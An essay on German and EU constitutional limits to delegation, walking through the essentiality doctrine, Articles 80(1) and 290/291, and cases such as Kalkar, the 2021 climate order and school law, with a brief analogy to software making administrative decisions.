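# Germany's essentiality doctrine, the EU's limits on delegation, and decisions an AI should not settle alone

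## Who may decide what: delegation in Germany, in the EU and to machines

In public law, delegation means giving another body the power to make rules or decisions that one could make oneself. A parliament delegates when it passes a food safety law and lets a ministry set the permitted amount of each additive. Modern states could hardly work without delegation, but many of their constitutions limit it.

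Judges in Germany and the European Union have worked out three such limits in some detail. Under the essentiality doctrine (*Wesentlichkeitslehre*), the German Federal Constitutional Court requires parliament to take all essential decisions itself, by statute. Under the Meroni doctrine, which goes back to a 1958 European judgment, the EU's specialised agencies may receive defined and reviewable powers but no wide discretion (freedom to choose between several lawful outcomes) to make policy. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), one of the EU's two main treaties, bars the EU legislature from delegating the "essential elements" of a law to the European Commission.

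Public authorities now hand decisions to software as well, so the question is whether these tests show more exactly than American law which decisions an AI should not settle alone. The main American standard is loose. According to the legal scholar Schütze's *'Delegated' Legislation in the (new) European Union* (2011), the US Supreme Court lets Congress delegate as long as the statute contains an "intelligible" principle, and when he wrote, it had not struck down any delegation as too broad since 1935. But the European courts made their tests for ministries, the Commission and agencies. Applying them to AI is an analogy, except where German and EU law already deals with software, such as in police data analysis and air passenger screening.

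### Why legislatures delegate

The democratic ideal of the nineteenth century was a parliament that adopted every general rule itself. Industrial society made that impractical. Schütze borrows an example from an American textbook: no parliament has the time or expertise to learn enough about tea chemistry and packaging to set limits for dust and artificial colouring. The executive could do such work faster, and its rules came to outnumber parliament's.

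The Deutscher Bundestag's *Reichweite der Wesentlichkeitslehre* (2015), a paper by the German federal parliament's research service on how far the essentiality doctrine reaches, gives similar reasons for delegation. Parliament has limited capacity and expertise. Some subjects depend on technical criteria outside the law that parliament could not competently settle once and for all. Where the facts change quickly, a rule that a ministry can revise at short notice may even protect people's rights better than a detailed statute. EUR-Lex's *The European Union's secondary law*, an official EU summary, gives a more modest explanation, that delegation lets the legislature concentrate on policy direction and objectives and avoid long technical debates.

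The objection is that the wrong people end up governing. The Bundestag is the only organ of the German state that voters elect directly, and its research service infers from this that parliament must take the basic decisions for the community itself. It could hand over those decisions without announcing it, by passing a statute so vague that a ministry takes the real decision. People also cannot foresee from a vague statute what officials may do to them, and courts have no clear standard for reviewing what officials do.

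Delegation in the EU also raises a concern about the member states' influence. National governments sit in the Council, one half of the EU legislature, and Schütze describes how they refused from the beginning to give the Commission powers unless their own committees could supervise it. The European Parliament pressed for its own controls later, after it became a co-legislator.

### Statute, ordinance and individual decision

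German lawyers rank the constitution, called the Basic Law, above statutes, statutes above ordinances, and ordinances above individual decisions. A hypothetical housing allowance for low-income tenants shows how these four levels relate.

Parliament creates the allowance by statute. Under Article 77 of the Basic Law (available in English on the legal database Legislationline), the Bundestag adopts federal statutes. The Bundesrat, made up of members of the governments of the sixteen federal states (the *Länder*), can object to them, and bills on some subjects need its consent.

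Rents change, so parliament may not want to fix in the statute the highest rent that counts towards the housing allowance in each town. It can instead authorise a minister to set these ceilings by ordinance (*Rechtsverordnung*, also translated as "statutory instrument"), a binding general rule that the executive makes under a statute, known as the enabling law. Under Article 80(1) of the Basic Law, parliament may give this power only to the Federal Government, a federal minister or the governments of the *Länder*, and the "content, purpose and scope of the authority conferred shall be specified in the law" (*Inhalt, Zweck und Ausmaß*; some translators prefer "extent" to "scope"). For the housing allowance, parliament would have to make clear that the minister may set rent ceilings, that they serve to keep the allowance in step with local rents, and how far the minister may raise or lower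 them.

The minister must state the legal basis in every ordinance. The minister may pass the power further down only if the statute allows it, and only by another ordinance. Many ordinances also need the consent of the Bundesrat.

Article 80(1) is less strict in practice than it sounds. According to the Bundestag's research service, parliament may use open-ended terms in an enabling law as long as the ordinary methods of interpretation make them precise enough for the executive to work with. Forecasts and risk assessments are recognised examples.

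At the lowest level, an official makes an individual decision by applying the statute and the ordinance to one person. For example, a tenant submits her payslips and lease, and the office sends her a notice stating an amount. The rules sometimes dictate the result, but they can also grant the official discretion, for instance to ignore the rent ceiling in a case of hardship. Under Article 83, the *Länder* carry out federal statutes in their own right unless the Basic Law provides otherwise, so the official usually does not work for the ministry that wrote the ordinance.

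Under the statutory reservation (*Vorbehalt des Gesetzes*), the executive may act in certain fields only on the basis of a statute. No article of the Basic Law states this principle explicitly, but lawyers derive it from parliamentary democracy, the rule of law and the fundamental rights, and nobody seriously disputes it. The essentiality doctrine builds on this principle. The Constitutional Court uses the doctrine to determine whether a matter needs a statute and, if so, how much parliament must regulate in it, with more essential matters requiring more detail.

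The doctrine therefore goes further than Article 80(1). Parliament can specify the content, purpose and extent of a minister's power and still violate the constitution if it had to take the decision itself. Whether a decision is essential depends above all on how severely it interferes with a fundamental right. However, the research service of the Deutscher Bundestag called the doctrine's exact reach a still unsolved legal problem and described the court's criteria as neither clear-cut nor exhaustive.

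### Legislative, delegated and implementing acts

In the EU, the legislature consists of the European Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and the Council, in which national ministers meet. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and fills in much of the detail once the legislature has adopted them. The legislature has also passed laws setting up specialised EU agencies, without a basis in the treaties for each one. One of them, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), supervises parts of the financial markets.

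Article 289 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* defines a legislative act as any regulation, directive or decision adopted through a legislative procedure, normally joint adoption by Parliament and Council. Schütze finds this purely procedural definition unsatisfying because it does not explain what makes a rule legislative in substance. The word "regulation" does not show whether an act is legislative either, since a regulation may come from Parliament and Council or from the Commission alone.

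Article 290(1) allows the legislature to empower the Commission to adopt delegated acts, which are "non-legislative acts of general application" that "supplement or amend certain non-essential elements of the legislative act". Supplementing a law means filling in details that the legislature left open, while amending it means changing or deleting something that the legislature wrote. The legislature must explicitly define the "objectives, content, scope and duration" of the delegation, a list that resembles the German one with a time limit added. It may not delegate the "essential elements of an area", which "shall be reserved for the legislative act". The treaty doesn't define "essential", so the EU's Court of Justice has had to work out a definition in its judgments.

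Parliament and the Council may reserve the right to revoke a delegation in the enabling law. They may also set a period after the Commission adopts a delegated act during which either of them can stop it from entering into force by objecting. To revoke or object, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, and the Council needs a qualified majority.

Implementing acts have a more modest purpose, at least on paper. Member states are primarily responsible for carrying out EU law, but sometimes they must all do it in the same way, for example by using a single form for a certificate. Where "uniform conditions for implementing legally binding Union acts are needed", Article 291(2) requires the legislature to confer the necessary power on the Commission or, in special cases, on the Council.

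Here the member states exercise control before adoption. The Commission must put its draft to a committee of their representatives, a system known as comitology. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) describes two procedures. In the examination procedure, a positive opinion allows adoption and a negative one blocks it, although the Commission may then revise the draft or take it to an appeal committee. If there is no qualified majority for or against the draft, the Commission may usually adopt it, but not, for example, when a simple majority of the committee opposes it. In the advisory procedure, the opinion does not bind the Commission. Refusals seem rare. In 2024, the committees for agriculture and for climate delivered 104 positive opinions between them and no negative ones.

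The two articles overlap, because a rule that secures uniform application of a law may well supplement that law too. The Court of Justice has left the legislature considerable freedom to choose which one to use. The resulting act must have the word "delegated" or "implementing" in its title, so readers can tell which kind it is.

Together, these acts make up most of EU law. *Legislative Output of the European Union* (Ovádek 2026), a running count of EU legislation, shows that most EU legal acts rest on another piece of EU law and not directly on a treaty. Gesamtmetall, a German metal industry group with an interest in lighter regulation, put the number of Commission acts in 2025 at 1,456, including 137 delegated acts and 1,196 implementing acts, according to osna.fm's *1,456 New Acts Spark Business Outcry*. These counts don't measure importance, so a table of fees counts as much as a ban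 on a chemical.

Articles 290 and 291 TFEU do not mention agencies. According to EUR-Lex, only the Commission can receive the power to adopt delegated acts, and Article 291(2) mentions only the Commission and the Council. The legislature has nevertheless given agencies powers, which is why the Meroni doctrine still matters.

### Three things a machine may do

Software can be used at any of these levels, and how much it decides depends on what people have already decided. The housing allowance is again an example.

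Suppose the statute and the ordinance set the income limits and rent ceilings, and a program calculates each tenant's allowance from them. The program applies criteria that people have set, and anyone with the rules, the tenant's papers and a calculator can check the result. Programmers may still get a rule wrong or have to choose one reading of an ambiguous sentence. Their code then determines a small part of the decision, and no minister has read it.

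A program may also propose a decision that a person approves. For example, an official may have discretion to ignore the rent ceiling in cases of hardship. The program reviews the file and recommends a yes or no, and the official signs. Lawyers call it endorsement when a competent body formally approves a decision that another body has prepared. How much control the official has depends on their time, information and authority to refuse. With two minutes for each file, most people would sign whatever the program recommended.

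Or the office supplies ten years of old files and tells the developers to find tenants in hardship, and the program sets the criteria itself by deriving from the files which features count and how much. Software that keeps changing its criteria or their weights as it processes new data is a self-learning system. People chose the goal and the files, but no legislator, minister or official chose the criteria that determine whether the tenant gets her money.

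Real systems mix these roles. A program can score applicants by criteria it derived from old files, while an official signs off on every result without knowing those criteria.

None of this is delegation in the sense of the two constitutional texts, because Article 80(1) contains a closed list of recipients, Article 290 names only the Commission, and neither mentions software. Formally, the minister or official remains the author of whatever the software produces. Anyone who wants to apply the delegation tests to AI therefore has to ask who in fact settled the matter and how much was left open when the software began its work. Even then, the comparison is imperfect, because members of parliament can question a minister and bring down a government, but with a program they can only call to account the people who bought it, built it or relied on it.

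## The Kalkar reactor and the Climate Act: what parliament had to decide itself

Since the 1970s, the German Constitutional Court has had to decide how much a statute may leave open. In 1978 it allowed parliament to leave the safety standard for a new type of nuclear reactor to the licensing authorities. In 2021 it did not allow parliament to leave Germany's greenhouse gas emissions after 2030 to an ordinance in the same open-ended way. Both subjects were technical and changing fast, and a wrong decision on either could harm millions of people, so the different outcomes help to show what the Court means by "essential".

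### Prisoners' letters

Until the early 1970s the statutory reservation had large gaps. German legal doctrine placed prisoners and pupils in a "special power relationship" (*besonderes Gewaltverhältnis*) with the state, which let the authorities restrict their fundamental rights through the authorities' own administrative rules. For example, the justice ministers of the *Länder* had agreed on regulations under which the head of a prison, or an officer the head had chosen, read the letters prisoners sent and received. The head could withhold a letter whose content seemed likely to harm the purpose of the sentence, the security and order of the prison, or public order.

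A prisoner challenged the withholding of mail, lost before the Higher Regional Court of Celle in 1968 and turned to the Federal Constitutional Court. The Court decided the case on 14 March 1972 in *關於「型罰執行留置受刑人書信是否侵害人民基本權利」之判決* (1972), the title Taiwan's judiciary gives its Chinese translation. It held that the state may limit the fundamental rights of prisoners, like those of anyone else, only by statute or on the basis of one, and only if the limit is indispensable for a public purpose that the Basic Law's order of values covers. The Court left it to a future prison act to draw the line between a prisoner's freedom of expression and the needs of a properly run prison. Because no such act existed yet, prisoners had to tolerate, for a transitional period, interferences without a statutory basis. The Court nevertheless found a violation of this prisoner's freedom of expression, quashed the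 Celle decision and sent the case back.

The Federal Government responded with a bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes über den Vollzug der Freiheitsstrafe und der freiheitsentziehenden Maßregeln*. In it, the government relied on the 1972 decision and acknowledged that statutes had so far regulated only prisoners' work and solitary confinement. The Prison Act entered into force on 1 January 1977. According to Dünkel's Japanese lecture *ドイツにおける受刑者の法的地位と行刑決定の法的コントロールの可能性*, Germany took about a hundred years to arrive at such a law, and the 1972 decision contributed more than anything else to its enactment.

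The prisoners' decision also changed school law. According to the research service of the Deutscher Bundestag, ministries commonly introduced school reforms by ordinance in the early 1970s. After the decision, the prevailing view was that parliaments had to take the essential decisions about schools as well. The Court later went further in prison law. Gerhardt (2007), writing as a judge of the Court in *Problems of Legislative Omission in the Federal Constitutional Court's Case-Law*, explains that for juvenile prisons the legislature must do more than authorise particular restrictions. It must itself develop an effective concept of rehabilitation and base the prison regime on it.

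### A licence for a fast breeder

The prisoners' decision established that a statute had to exist. A later dispute over a nuclear power station at Kalkar, a town on the lower Rhine, raised the question of how much a statute had to contain.

The plant, called SNR-300, was a fast breeder, a reactor that produces more fissile material (mainly plutonium) than it uses up. The licensing authorities granted it a first partial construction permit on 18 December 1972 under section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act, which the Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) examines in detail. Anyone building or running a nuclear installation needed a licence, and to get one they had to take "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology" against damage. The Act did not list permissible reactor types or set a numerical limit for the risk of an accident.

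The owner of a farm less than a mile from the site sued to have the permit revoked. The administrative court in Düsseldorf dismissed his claim, and he appealed to the higher administrative court in Münster. The Münster judges doubted that section 7 was constitutional. An ordinary German court cannot set aside a federal statute itself. As Gerhardt explains, if a court considers a statute unconstitutional and its decision depends on that statute, it submits the question to the Constitutional Court, and the Münster judges did so.

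*Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act* (1978), a summary of the referral, reports the judges' conclusion that the section violated the separation of powers, parliamentary democracy and the rule of law insofar as it allowed the authorities to license fast breeders. A country that relied on breeders would have to produce and recycle large amounts of plutonium, with serious consequences for public safety and, they feared, for civil liberties. In their view, only parliament could take a step with such consequences, and it had never done so for this type of reactor.

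The parties disagreed about how far the doctrine reached. *【快滋生反應器核電廠案】判決* (1978), another Taiwanese translation of a Federal Constitutional Court judgment, records the Federal Government's reply that the Münster judges had overextended the essentiality doctrine and misjudged where breeder technology would lead. The government considered the Atomic Energy Act sufficient evidence of parliament's leading role in the peaceful use of nuclear energy. The farmer warned of the effects of a plutonium economy and argued that the licensing clause violated the right to life and physical integrity. Another participant defended the Act and pointed out that the Kalkar reactor was only experimental.

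### Parliament's part and the executive's part

On 8 August 1978 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld section 7. It confirmed that the legislature must take all essential decisions itself in fundamental areas, above all where the state regulates fundamental rights. But it rejected the idea that parliament must therefore decide everything important. The Basic Law gives some far-reaching political decisions to other organs. The chancellor, for instance, sets the general guidelines of policy, and the president may dissolve the Bundestag in certain situations. Voters directly elect only the members of parliament, but the Court did not accept that the other organs therefore lack democratic legitimacy.

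The Court then held that the decision whether to permit the peaceful use of nuclear energy in Germany was essential, because it would deeply affect citizens' freedom, equality and general living conditions and would require intensive regulation. The rules on licensing nuclear installations were also essential. Parliament had settled both in the Atomic Energy Act. It did not also have to choose between types of reactor. According to the Bundestag's research service, the Court did not consider the approval of each type that could qualify for a licence essential. Nor did parliament have to state in the Act that it accepted the particular risks of breeders, for which it bore political responsibility in any case.

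This left the safety standard, on which the Act was most open. The Court compared three formulas that a legislature can use when technology keeps changing:

- A statute can refer to "generally recognised technical rules". Officials and judges then only have to find out what most practitioners in the field think, but majority opinion lags behind new technology.
- It can refer to the "state of the art". Officials no longer have to wait for general recognition or practical confirmation, but they will find it harder to establish and assess the facts.
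- It can refer to existing scientific knowledge as well, as section 7 did. This ties the required precautions most closely to new findings.

The formula in section 7 raises the required level of protection as knowledge grows, without parliament having to amend the Act each time. The Court called this "dynamic protection of fundamental rights". It doubted that anyone could write a fixed safety standard for reactors. Even if somebody could, such a standard would hold back technical development and soon protect people less well than the open formula. The Court accepted that the open formula would leave citizens and companies with some legal uncertainty. It also acknowledged that when the legislature uses undefined terms, the authorities and, in a dispute, the judges face the difficulty of giving them specific content.

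The hardest part to justify was the residual risk, the chance of damage that nobody can rule out with absolute certainty. The Act left the executive to determine what kind of risk, and how much of it, was acceptable. But the Court inferred from the Act's protective purpose that the probability of an accident had to be as low as possible, and even lower when the possible harm was graver. The authorities therefore could not trade safety for cheap electricity as they saw fit. Within those limits, the Court thought them better equipped than the legislature to assess risks that depend on many changing circumstances.

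Kalkar was a prototype, and building it did not commit Germany to using breeder reactors industrially. The legislature would decide on that in the 1990s at the earliest. Under the judgment, the constitution could oblige the legislature to re-examine its original decision if new developments cast doubt on the basis for it. The judges declined to predict such developments because they had no legal criteria for doing so. The minutes in the Deutscher Bundestag's *125. Sitzung* (1978) show that the Kalkar prototype came up again in parliament on 14 December 1978, four months after the judgment, together with a motion for a commission of inquiry.

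### What counts for and against essentiality

In the Kalkar case, the Federal Constitutional Court had to answer both questions of the essentiality doctrine: whether a matter needs a statute and how detailed that statute must be. The court uses similar criteria for both, mainly the subject matter and the intensity of the regulation, with particular attention to the fundamental rights involved. One subject can therefore contain both essential and inessential decisions. Nuclear energy needed a statute that set the conditions for a licence, but the executive could decide matters below that level.

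Besides the severity of the interference, which counts most, the research service of the Deutscher Bundestag lists several factors in favour of essentiality:

- the number of people to whom the rule applies
- how long its effects last
- serious financial consequences
- considerable effects on the structure of the state, or on the community at large
- whether the rule gives content to an open provision of the constitution
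- whether it affects people directly and on purpose, and not merely as a side effect.

Rapid change, technical complexity, and parliament's limited time and expertise favour leaving a matter to the executive, and these are also the usual reasons for delegation.

The Court does not treat the existence or intensity of a political dispute as decisive, although several legal scholars disagree. If controversy were enough, any group could force parliament to decide what an ordinance would otherwise settle, just by protesting loudly. Still, the scholars' position has some appeal, because people who quarrel about a rule usually think it matters. So far the Court has applied the doctrine only to matters that touch on fundamental rights, but has left open the possibility of extending it.

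Nobody has assigned weights to these factors, which is one reason critics call the doctrine vague. In a 2021 climate case, the court applied the same factors and reached a different outcome.

### Germany's emissions after 2030

The Federal Climate Change Act of 12 December 2019 required Germany to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55 per cent by 2030 compared with 1990. An annex divided the permitted emissions among six sectors. Transport, for example, could emit 150 million tonnes in 2020 and 95 million in 2030, with a figure for every year in between. (The figures are in CO2 equivalents, which make different greenhouse gases comparable.)

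The Act contained no figures for the period after 2030. Section 4(6) required the Federal Government to set "annually decreasing emission amounts for further periods" by ordinance in 2025. The amounts had to be consistent with the Act's climate targets and with EU law, and the ordinance needed the Bundestag's consent. An earlier government plan had aimed to cut emissions by at least 70 per cent by 2040, but parliament put no 2040 target in the Act.

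Several groups, including German minors, residents of German islands, and people from Bangladesh and Nepal, filed constitutional complaints, arguing mainly that the state was doing too little about climate change. In its unanimous *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021), the Federal Constitutional Court rejected most of their arguments but agreed with some of the complainants about the period after 2030.

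Germany's Advisory Council on the Environment had estimated that the country could still emit 6.7 billion tonnes of CO2 from 2020 onwards. This was Germany's share of the global amount that would limit warming to 1.75°C with a probability of 67 per cent. The Federal Constitutional Court added up the yearly amounts in the Climate Act's annex and got about 7 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases, of which a little over 6 billion would be CO2. That left less than 1 billion tonnes of CO2 for the years from 2031 onwards, barely enough for one more year at the emission level expected by then.

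The estimate was too uncertain for the Court to treat 6.7 billion tonnes as a legal limit, so it did not strike down the amounts up to 2030. But the true budget could be smaller as well as larger. The more Germany emitted before 2031, the more drastically the state might later have to restrict driving, heating, production and almost everything else that still causes emissions. Parliament therefore had to spread the burden over time to protect future freedom. That meant showing people early how emissions would fall after 2030, so that they could develop alternatives. Section 4(6) did not guarantee this, because a single ordinance in 2025 that covered only 2031 and 2032 would have satisfied its wording.

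This reasoning concerns proportionality and the protection of freedom over time. It would have required a longer and earlier plan no matter who drew it up. The Court applied the essentiality doctrine to the separate question of who had to set the amounts.

### What Article 80(1) required

Article 80(1) requires an enabling law to define the content, purpose and extent of the power it grants. The Federal Constitutional Court said that how precisely parliament must do this depends partly on how severely the rules will affect people, with more serious effects requiring more precision. In this respect, the Court said, Article 80(1) overlaps with the statutory reservation, which requires the legislature itself to set the decisive basic rules in any area of law that affects citizens' freedom and equality in essential ways.

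The Court required this because it valued public debate. Decisions of great significance should follow a procedure that lets the public form and express opinions, and that makes elected representatives discuss openly whether an interference with fundamental rights is necessary and how far it should go. The procedure must be transparent and involve the parliamentary opposition. A ministry can consult experts and publish a draft, but the opposition takes no part in its decisions.

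As in 1978, the Court added that parliament does not have to decide everything itself. The separation of powers is also meant to make decisions as correct as possible, so each decision should be taken by the organ whose organisation, composition and procedure suit it best. The complexity of a subject can therefore limit how much the legislature must regulate. Parliament may involve the executive even where basic freedoms are at stake, provided that it clarifies the essential questions itself or through a sufficiently precise enabling law, and as long as no functional limits of legislation stand in the way.

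The Court considered the yearly amounts essential because it expected that they would be scarce after 2030 and would require serious interferences with fundamental rights. Setting them also meant choosing between people at different times, because emissions the state allows in one year are no longer available later, and the choice is practically irreversible. The Court thought the public should be able to discuss in a legislative procedure how to distribute this burden.

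The Act gave the government almost no guidance on setting the amounts. They had to decrease every year, but the Court pointed out that Article 20a, the Basic Law's provision on protecting the natural foundations of life, already required this. Parliament had not said when the amounts should fall or by how much, or even required equal steps.

A rough calculation shows how much this left open. The sectoral amounts for 2030 add up to 543 million tonnes. If a government reduced them in equal steps to zero in 2050, the year for which the Act envisaged greenhouse gas neutrality, Germany would emit about 5.2 billion tonnes after 2030. If it instead cut only 5 million tonnes a year until 2049 and then stopped all emissions at once, the total would be about 9.4 billion tonnes, and people living in 2050 would face an abrupt change that their parents avoided. Both paths decrease every year and reach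 zero in 2050, though other constitutional rules might well forbid the second.

The Court allowed parliament either to set the emission amounts itself, step by step, or to give the government essential criteria for calculating them. For example, parliament could fix percentage reductions for certain target years and add rules about the path towards them, since a target for 2040 would leave emissions in 2035 largely open. The government could then regulate the remaining details by ordinance. The Court also accepted that nobody could sensibly fix the whole path to 2050 in advance, because technology and behaviour were too hard to predict.

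### Why the Bundestag's consent was not enough

The government's ordinance needed the Bundestag's consent to take effect, but Section 4(6) made parliament's control rather weak. If the Bundestag had not considered the ordinance within six sitting weeks of receiving it, its silence counted as consent.

The Federal Constitutional Court's objection did not depend on that clause and would have applied even if the Bundestag had expressly voted in favour. The court held that merely approving the government's ordinance cannot replace the legislative procedure or the legitimacy it confers. An important reason for requiring a statute was the procedure's public function, which a vote of consent does not perform.

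The difference is more than formal, even though the same members of parliament would vote in both cases. In a parliamentary system the government can usually count on a majority, so that majority's consent adds little to a decision its own ministers have prepared. A legislative procedure gives the opposition and the public time to examine the alternatives. The Court relied on the same feature elsewhere in the order, where it refused to impose on parliament a general duty to investigate the facts or give reasons for a law. It explained that the Basic Law leaves it to public debate to produce an adequate factual basis. It would be odd to excuse parliament from those duties because its procedure is public and then let it use a much less public one. Approval by a body that did not work out the decision also causes difficulties in EU law, most clearly in the sale of Banco Popular.

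The Court left the provisions in force, because declaring the Act void would also have removed the limits on emissions up to 2030. It gave the legislature until 31 December 2022 to regulate the reduction targets from 2031 in more detail. The legislature also raised the target for 2030 from 55 to 65 per cent, although the Court had not found the old one unconstitutional.

### Do the factors predict the results?

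If the factors work as a test, a lawyer should be able to use them to predict which of the two open-ended powers the Court would accept. The following table applies them to both.

| Factor | Safety standard for the breeder | Emission amounts after 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of interference | Danger to life and health in an accident | Deep restrictions on everyday freedom |
| People affected | Neighbours, and many more in a serious accident | Practically everyone in Germany |
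| Duration | Decades, and longer for the waste | Decades, with practically irreversible effects |
| Cost | High | Very high |
| Effect on state and community | Disputed, since breeders might never come into general use | Changes to infrastructure, administration and the economy |
| Rapid change | Yes | Yes |
| Technical complexity | Very high | High |
| Parliament's capacity | Hardly able to assess and update reactor risks | Had already set yearly amounts up to 2030 |
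| Outcome | The executive may decide | Parliament must decide or set criteria |

The factors in the table support the actual outcomes, but only slightly. Emission limits affect more people with greater certainty. A reactor accident may never happen, but if it did, the interference with the right to life could hardly be more severe. In both cases, rapid change and technical complexity are reasons to leave decisions to the executive, and the Court said that changing circumstances and growing knowledge would shape the transition to climate neutrality too. The cases differ most clearly in parliament's capacity to decide. Parliament had been able to write annual figures for six sectors into an annex, so it could hardly claim that it was unable to set any for the following decade. The Court did not use this argument, however, and mentioned the functional limits of legislation only in general terms.

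A lawyer could therefore have predicted that nuclear energy and climate policy each needed a statute, but she could not have confidently worked out from the factors alone how detailed each one had to be.

The Federal Constitutional Court relied on the purpose of leaving the matter open. It cited the Kalkar judgment and called its idea of dynamic protection legitimate, but considered it irrelevant to the emission amounts. At Kalkar, open wording allowed safety requirements to keep up with science. In climate policy, the law had to prompt new developments. Companies and households would not invest in alternatives until they knew when emissions would become scarce, so an open power delayed the information people needed to protect their future freedom.

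The two statutes also differed in how much direction they gave. The authorities at Kalkar had to look for the best possible protection, and a physicist who knew the reactor could tell them, at least in principle, whether a precaution was necessary. Climate science can estimate the total emissions budget, but it could not tell the government how to divide the remaining emissions between 2031 and 2045, because that depends on how one weighs the interests of people in different decades against each other. The word "decreasing" in section 4(6) did not settle the division either. If the Atomic Energy Act had similarly required only that reactors become a little safer every year, the judges in 1978 would probably have been less willing to accept it.

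The legal form of the two powers may also have mattered. The Kalkar authorities licensed one plant, and the neighbouring farmer could ask a court to check whether they had applied the statutory standard correctly. The government's ordinance would have set binding amounts for the whole economy, and section 4(6) would have given judges hardly any standard for checking them. The Court did not make this comparison, but it fits the general purpose of requiring precise statutes.

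The distinction is weak on residual risk. How safe a reactor must be is not a purely scientific question, because someone has to decide how much danger its neighbours should bear so that other people can have electricity. That choice distributes a burden, much as the choice about emissions does, and in 1978 the Court left it to the executive. It could do so only because it read the Atomic Energy Act as requiring the probability of an accident to be kept as low as possible. If it had read the Act as letting the authorities balance safety against other interests, the Court's later reasoning on emission amounts would also have counted against the Kalkar licence.

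## School rules and university places: how the German test sorts similar cases

Reactors and emission limits differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference decided the two cases. School and university cases are easier to compare because German courts have ruled on many of them since the 1970s, and the same rights recur: the parents' right to bring up their children, and the pupils' right to develop their personality and choose an occupation. The essentiality doctrine should be predictable in these cases if it is predictable at all.

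### Expulsion and repeating a year

A pupil in Hesse had to leave school after repeatedly failing to move up to the next year. The state's education minister had set the conditions for this in a 1977 promotion ordinance. The enabling law, a 1969 act on school administration, allowed the minister to make general rules on admission, transfer, expulsion, promotion, examinations and similar matters, but did not specify the conditions.

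The Federal Constitutional Court decided the pupil's complaint in 1981. The pupil argued that parliament itself had to regulate forced departure from a school, and that nobody could foresee from the act what the ordinance would contain. The Hessian premier agreed that forced departure affects a pupil's social position and fundamental rights, but thought that parliament only had to make the basic decision and could leave the details to the minister.

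The Court treated exclusion from a school for bad marks differently from having to repeat a year. According to the research service of the Deutscher Bundestag, it regarded forced exclusion as a very severe interference, particularly if the pupil may no longer attend any school of that type. A clause that merely named the subject was not enough to authorise it. Having to repeat a year was far less severe, so an ordinance could set the conditions. The Court added that the subject was so varied and complex that a legislature would be overwhelmed if it had to write the conditions itself.

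This case isolates severity better than most because the minister regulated both measures under the same clause. In practice, though, the two measures are hard to separate. A pupil expelled for repeated failures is expelled because of earlier decisions not to promote them, and an ordinance may determine when a pupil fails. Parliament therefore controls how many failures lead to expulsion, but only partly controls what counts as a failure.

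Statutes on school discipline can be quite specific. A decision of the Bavarian constitutional court (*Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs*) quotes a provision that lists the permitted measures and says who may impose each. For instance, a teacher may issue a written reprimand, but only the head may exclude a pupil from a subject for up to four weeks. Hesse's School Act (Hessisches Kultusministerium, 2026) has sections on disciplinary measures and on promotion and repeating a year. The Hessian parliament has therefore legislated on a matter that the Court would have let it leave to the minister.

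### Sex education, foreign languages and spelling

In 1977 the Court held that parliament must decide whether schools introduce sex education. It exempted lessons that only convey biological and other facts, because these interfere much less with parents' right to pass on their own values.

The research service of the Deutscher Bundestag also lists the choice of a compulsory foreign language as essential. It attributes this ruling to the Constitutional Court, but the ruling came from the Federal Administrative Court, Germany's highest court for most disputes with public authorities. A child's first foreign language limits their later options. For example, a pupil who started with Latin cannot easily move to a school where the other pupils have already had two years of English. A Hessian court used a similar argument against a 1972 reform of the upper years of the *Gymnasium*, the type of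 school that leads to university. It said that the organisation of those years affected pupils' career prospects so strongly that an ordinance was not enough.

Parents who opposed the German spelling reform therefore had some reason for hope. In 1995 the education ministers of the *Länder* agreed on new rules, to take effect in 1998. The rules replaced *ß* with *ss* after short vowels (*Fluss*), kept all three consonants in compounds such as *Schifffahrt* and made many commas optional. In Schleswig-Holstein the ministry introduced the rules in schools by circular, without even an ordinance.

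Two parents of primary school children went to court, objecting that linguists had invented the new spelling, that they could no longer help their children with homework as before, and that the books at home would confuse the children. In their view, a statute on who may change the rules and by what procedure would have been enough, and they did not want parliament to vote on individual spellings.

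The Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) rejected their complaint in its *Urteil des Ersten Senats vom 14. Juli 1998*. It asked how severely the reform affected fundamental rights and whether it substantially shifted the boundary between the parents' right and the state's educational task, to the parents' disadvantage. The judges thought it did not. Apart from the change to *ß*, the reform affected only about 0.5 per cent of the vocabulary. People who kept the old spelling could still communicate with those who used the new one. Until at least July 2005, teachers would mark old spellings as outdated but not as mistakes.

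The state's School Act already required primary schools to teach basic knowledge and skills, including correct writing, and the reform added no new general aim. The Court also thought education ministries were better equipped than parliaments to judge how children learn to write. It did not treat the considerable costs to publishers as an interference with their freedom of occupation, because the reform regulated lessons and affected businesses only indirectly.

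Citing its sex education decision, the Court described spelling lessons as value-free teaching of knowledge, for which schools are better suited than parents. This explains why sex education needed a statute and spelling did not. It does not explain the foreign language case, since Latin grammar is as value-free as spelling. The effect on a child's later choices explains that case better, because the foreign language a child is taught can make it harder to change schools, while spelling rules do not.

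The judges limited part of their conclusion to a reform of this size. A more extensive proposal from 1988 would have changed *Kaiser*, *Boot* and *Aal* (emperor, boat and eel) to *Keiser*, *Bot* and *Al*. It is less certain that a ministry could have introduced that version by circular, because children taught the new spelling might have struggled with older books.

### Does controversy make a matter essential?

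The spelling reform caused a bitter public dispute. Citizens' initiatives campaigned against it, and the large German-language news agencies decided not to adopt it for the time being. In March 1998 the Bundestag resolved that language belongs to the people. Parents obtained interim orders from the higher administrative courts of Lower Saxony and Saxony, but the higher administrative court of Schleswig-Holstein ruled against them.

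The Bundesverfassungsgericht held that the dispute alone did not make the reform essential. Where fundamental rights are involved, "essential" normally means essential for exercising those rights. The judges unanimously rejected the complaint, according to an official paper of the Deutscher Bundestag.

The research service of the Deutscher Bundestag names Roman Herzog, Sven Hölscheidt and Andreas Voßkuhle among the scholars who would give controversy more weight. Herzog and Voßkuhle both served as president of the Court. The Court's own reasons for requiring statutes partly support these scholars. If parliament must legislate so that the public can form an opinion and the opposition can take part, the procedure is most useful where people disagree. A test based on severity alone may miss such cases, because a rule can change little in each person's life and still matter to a great many people,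 who then have no public procedure in which to contest it.

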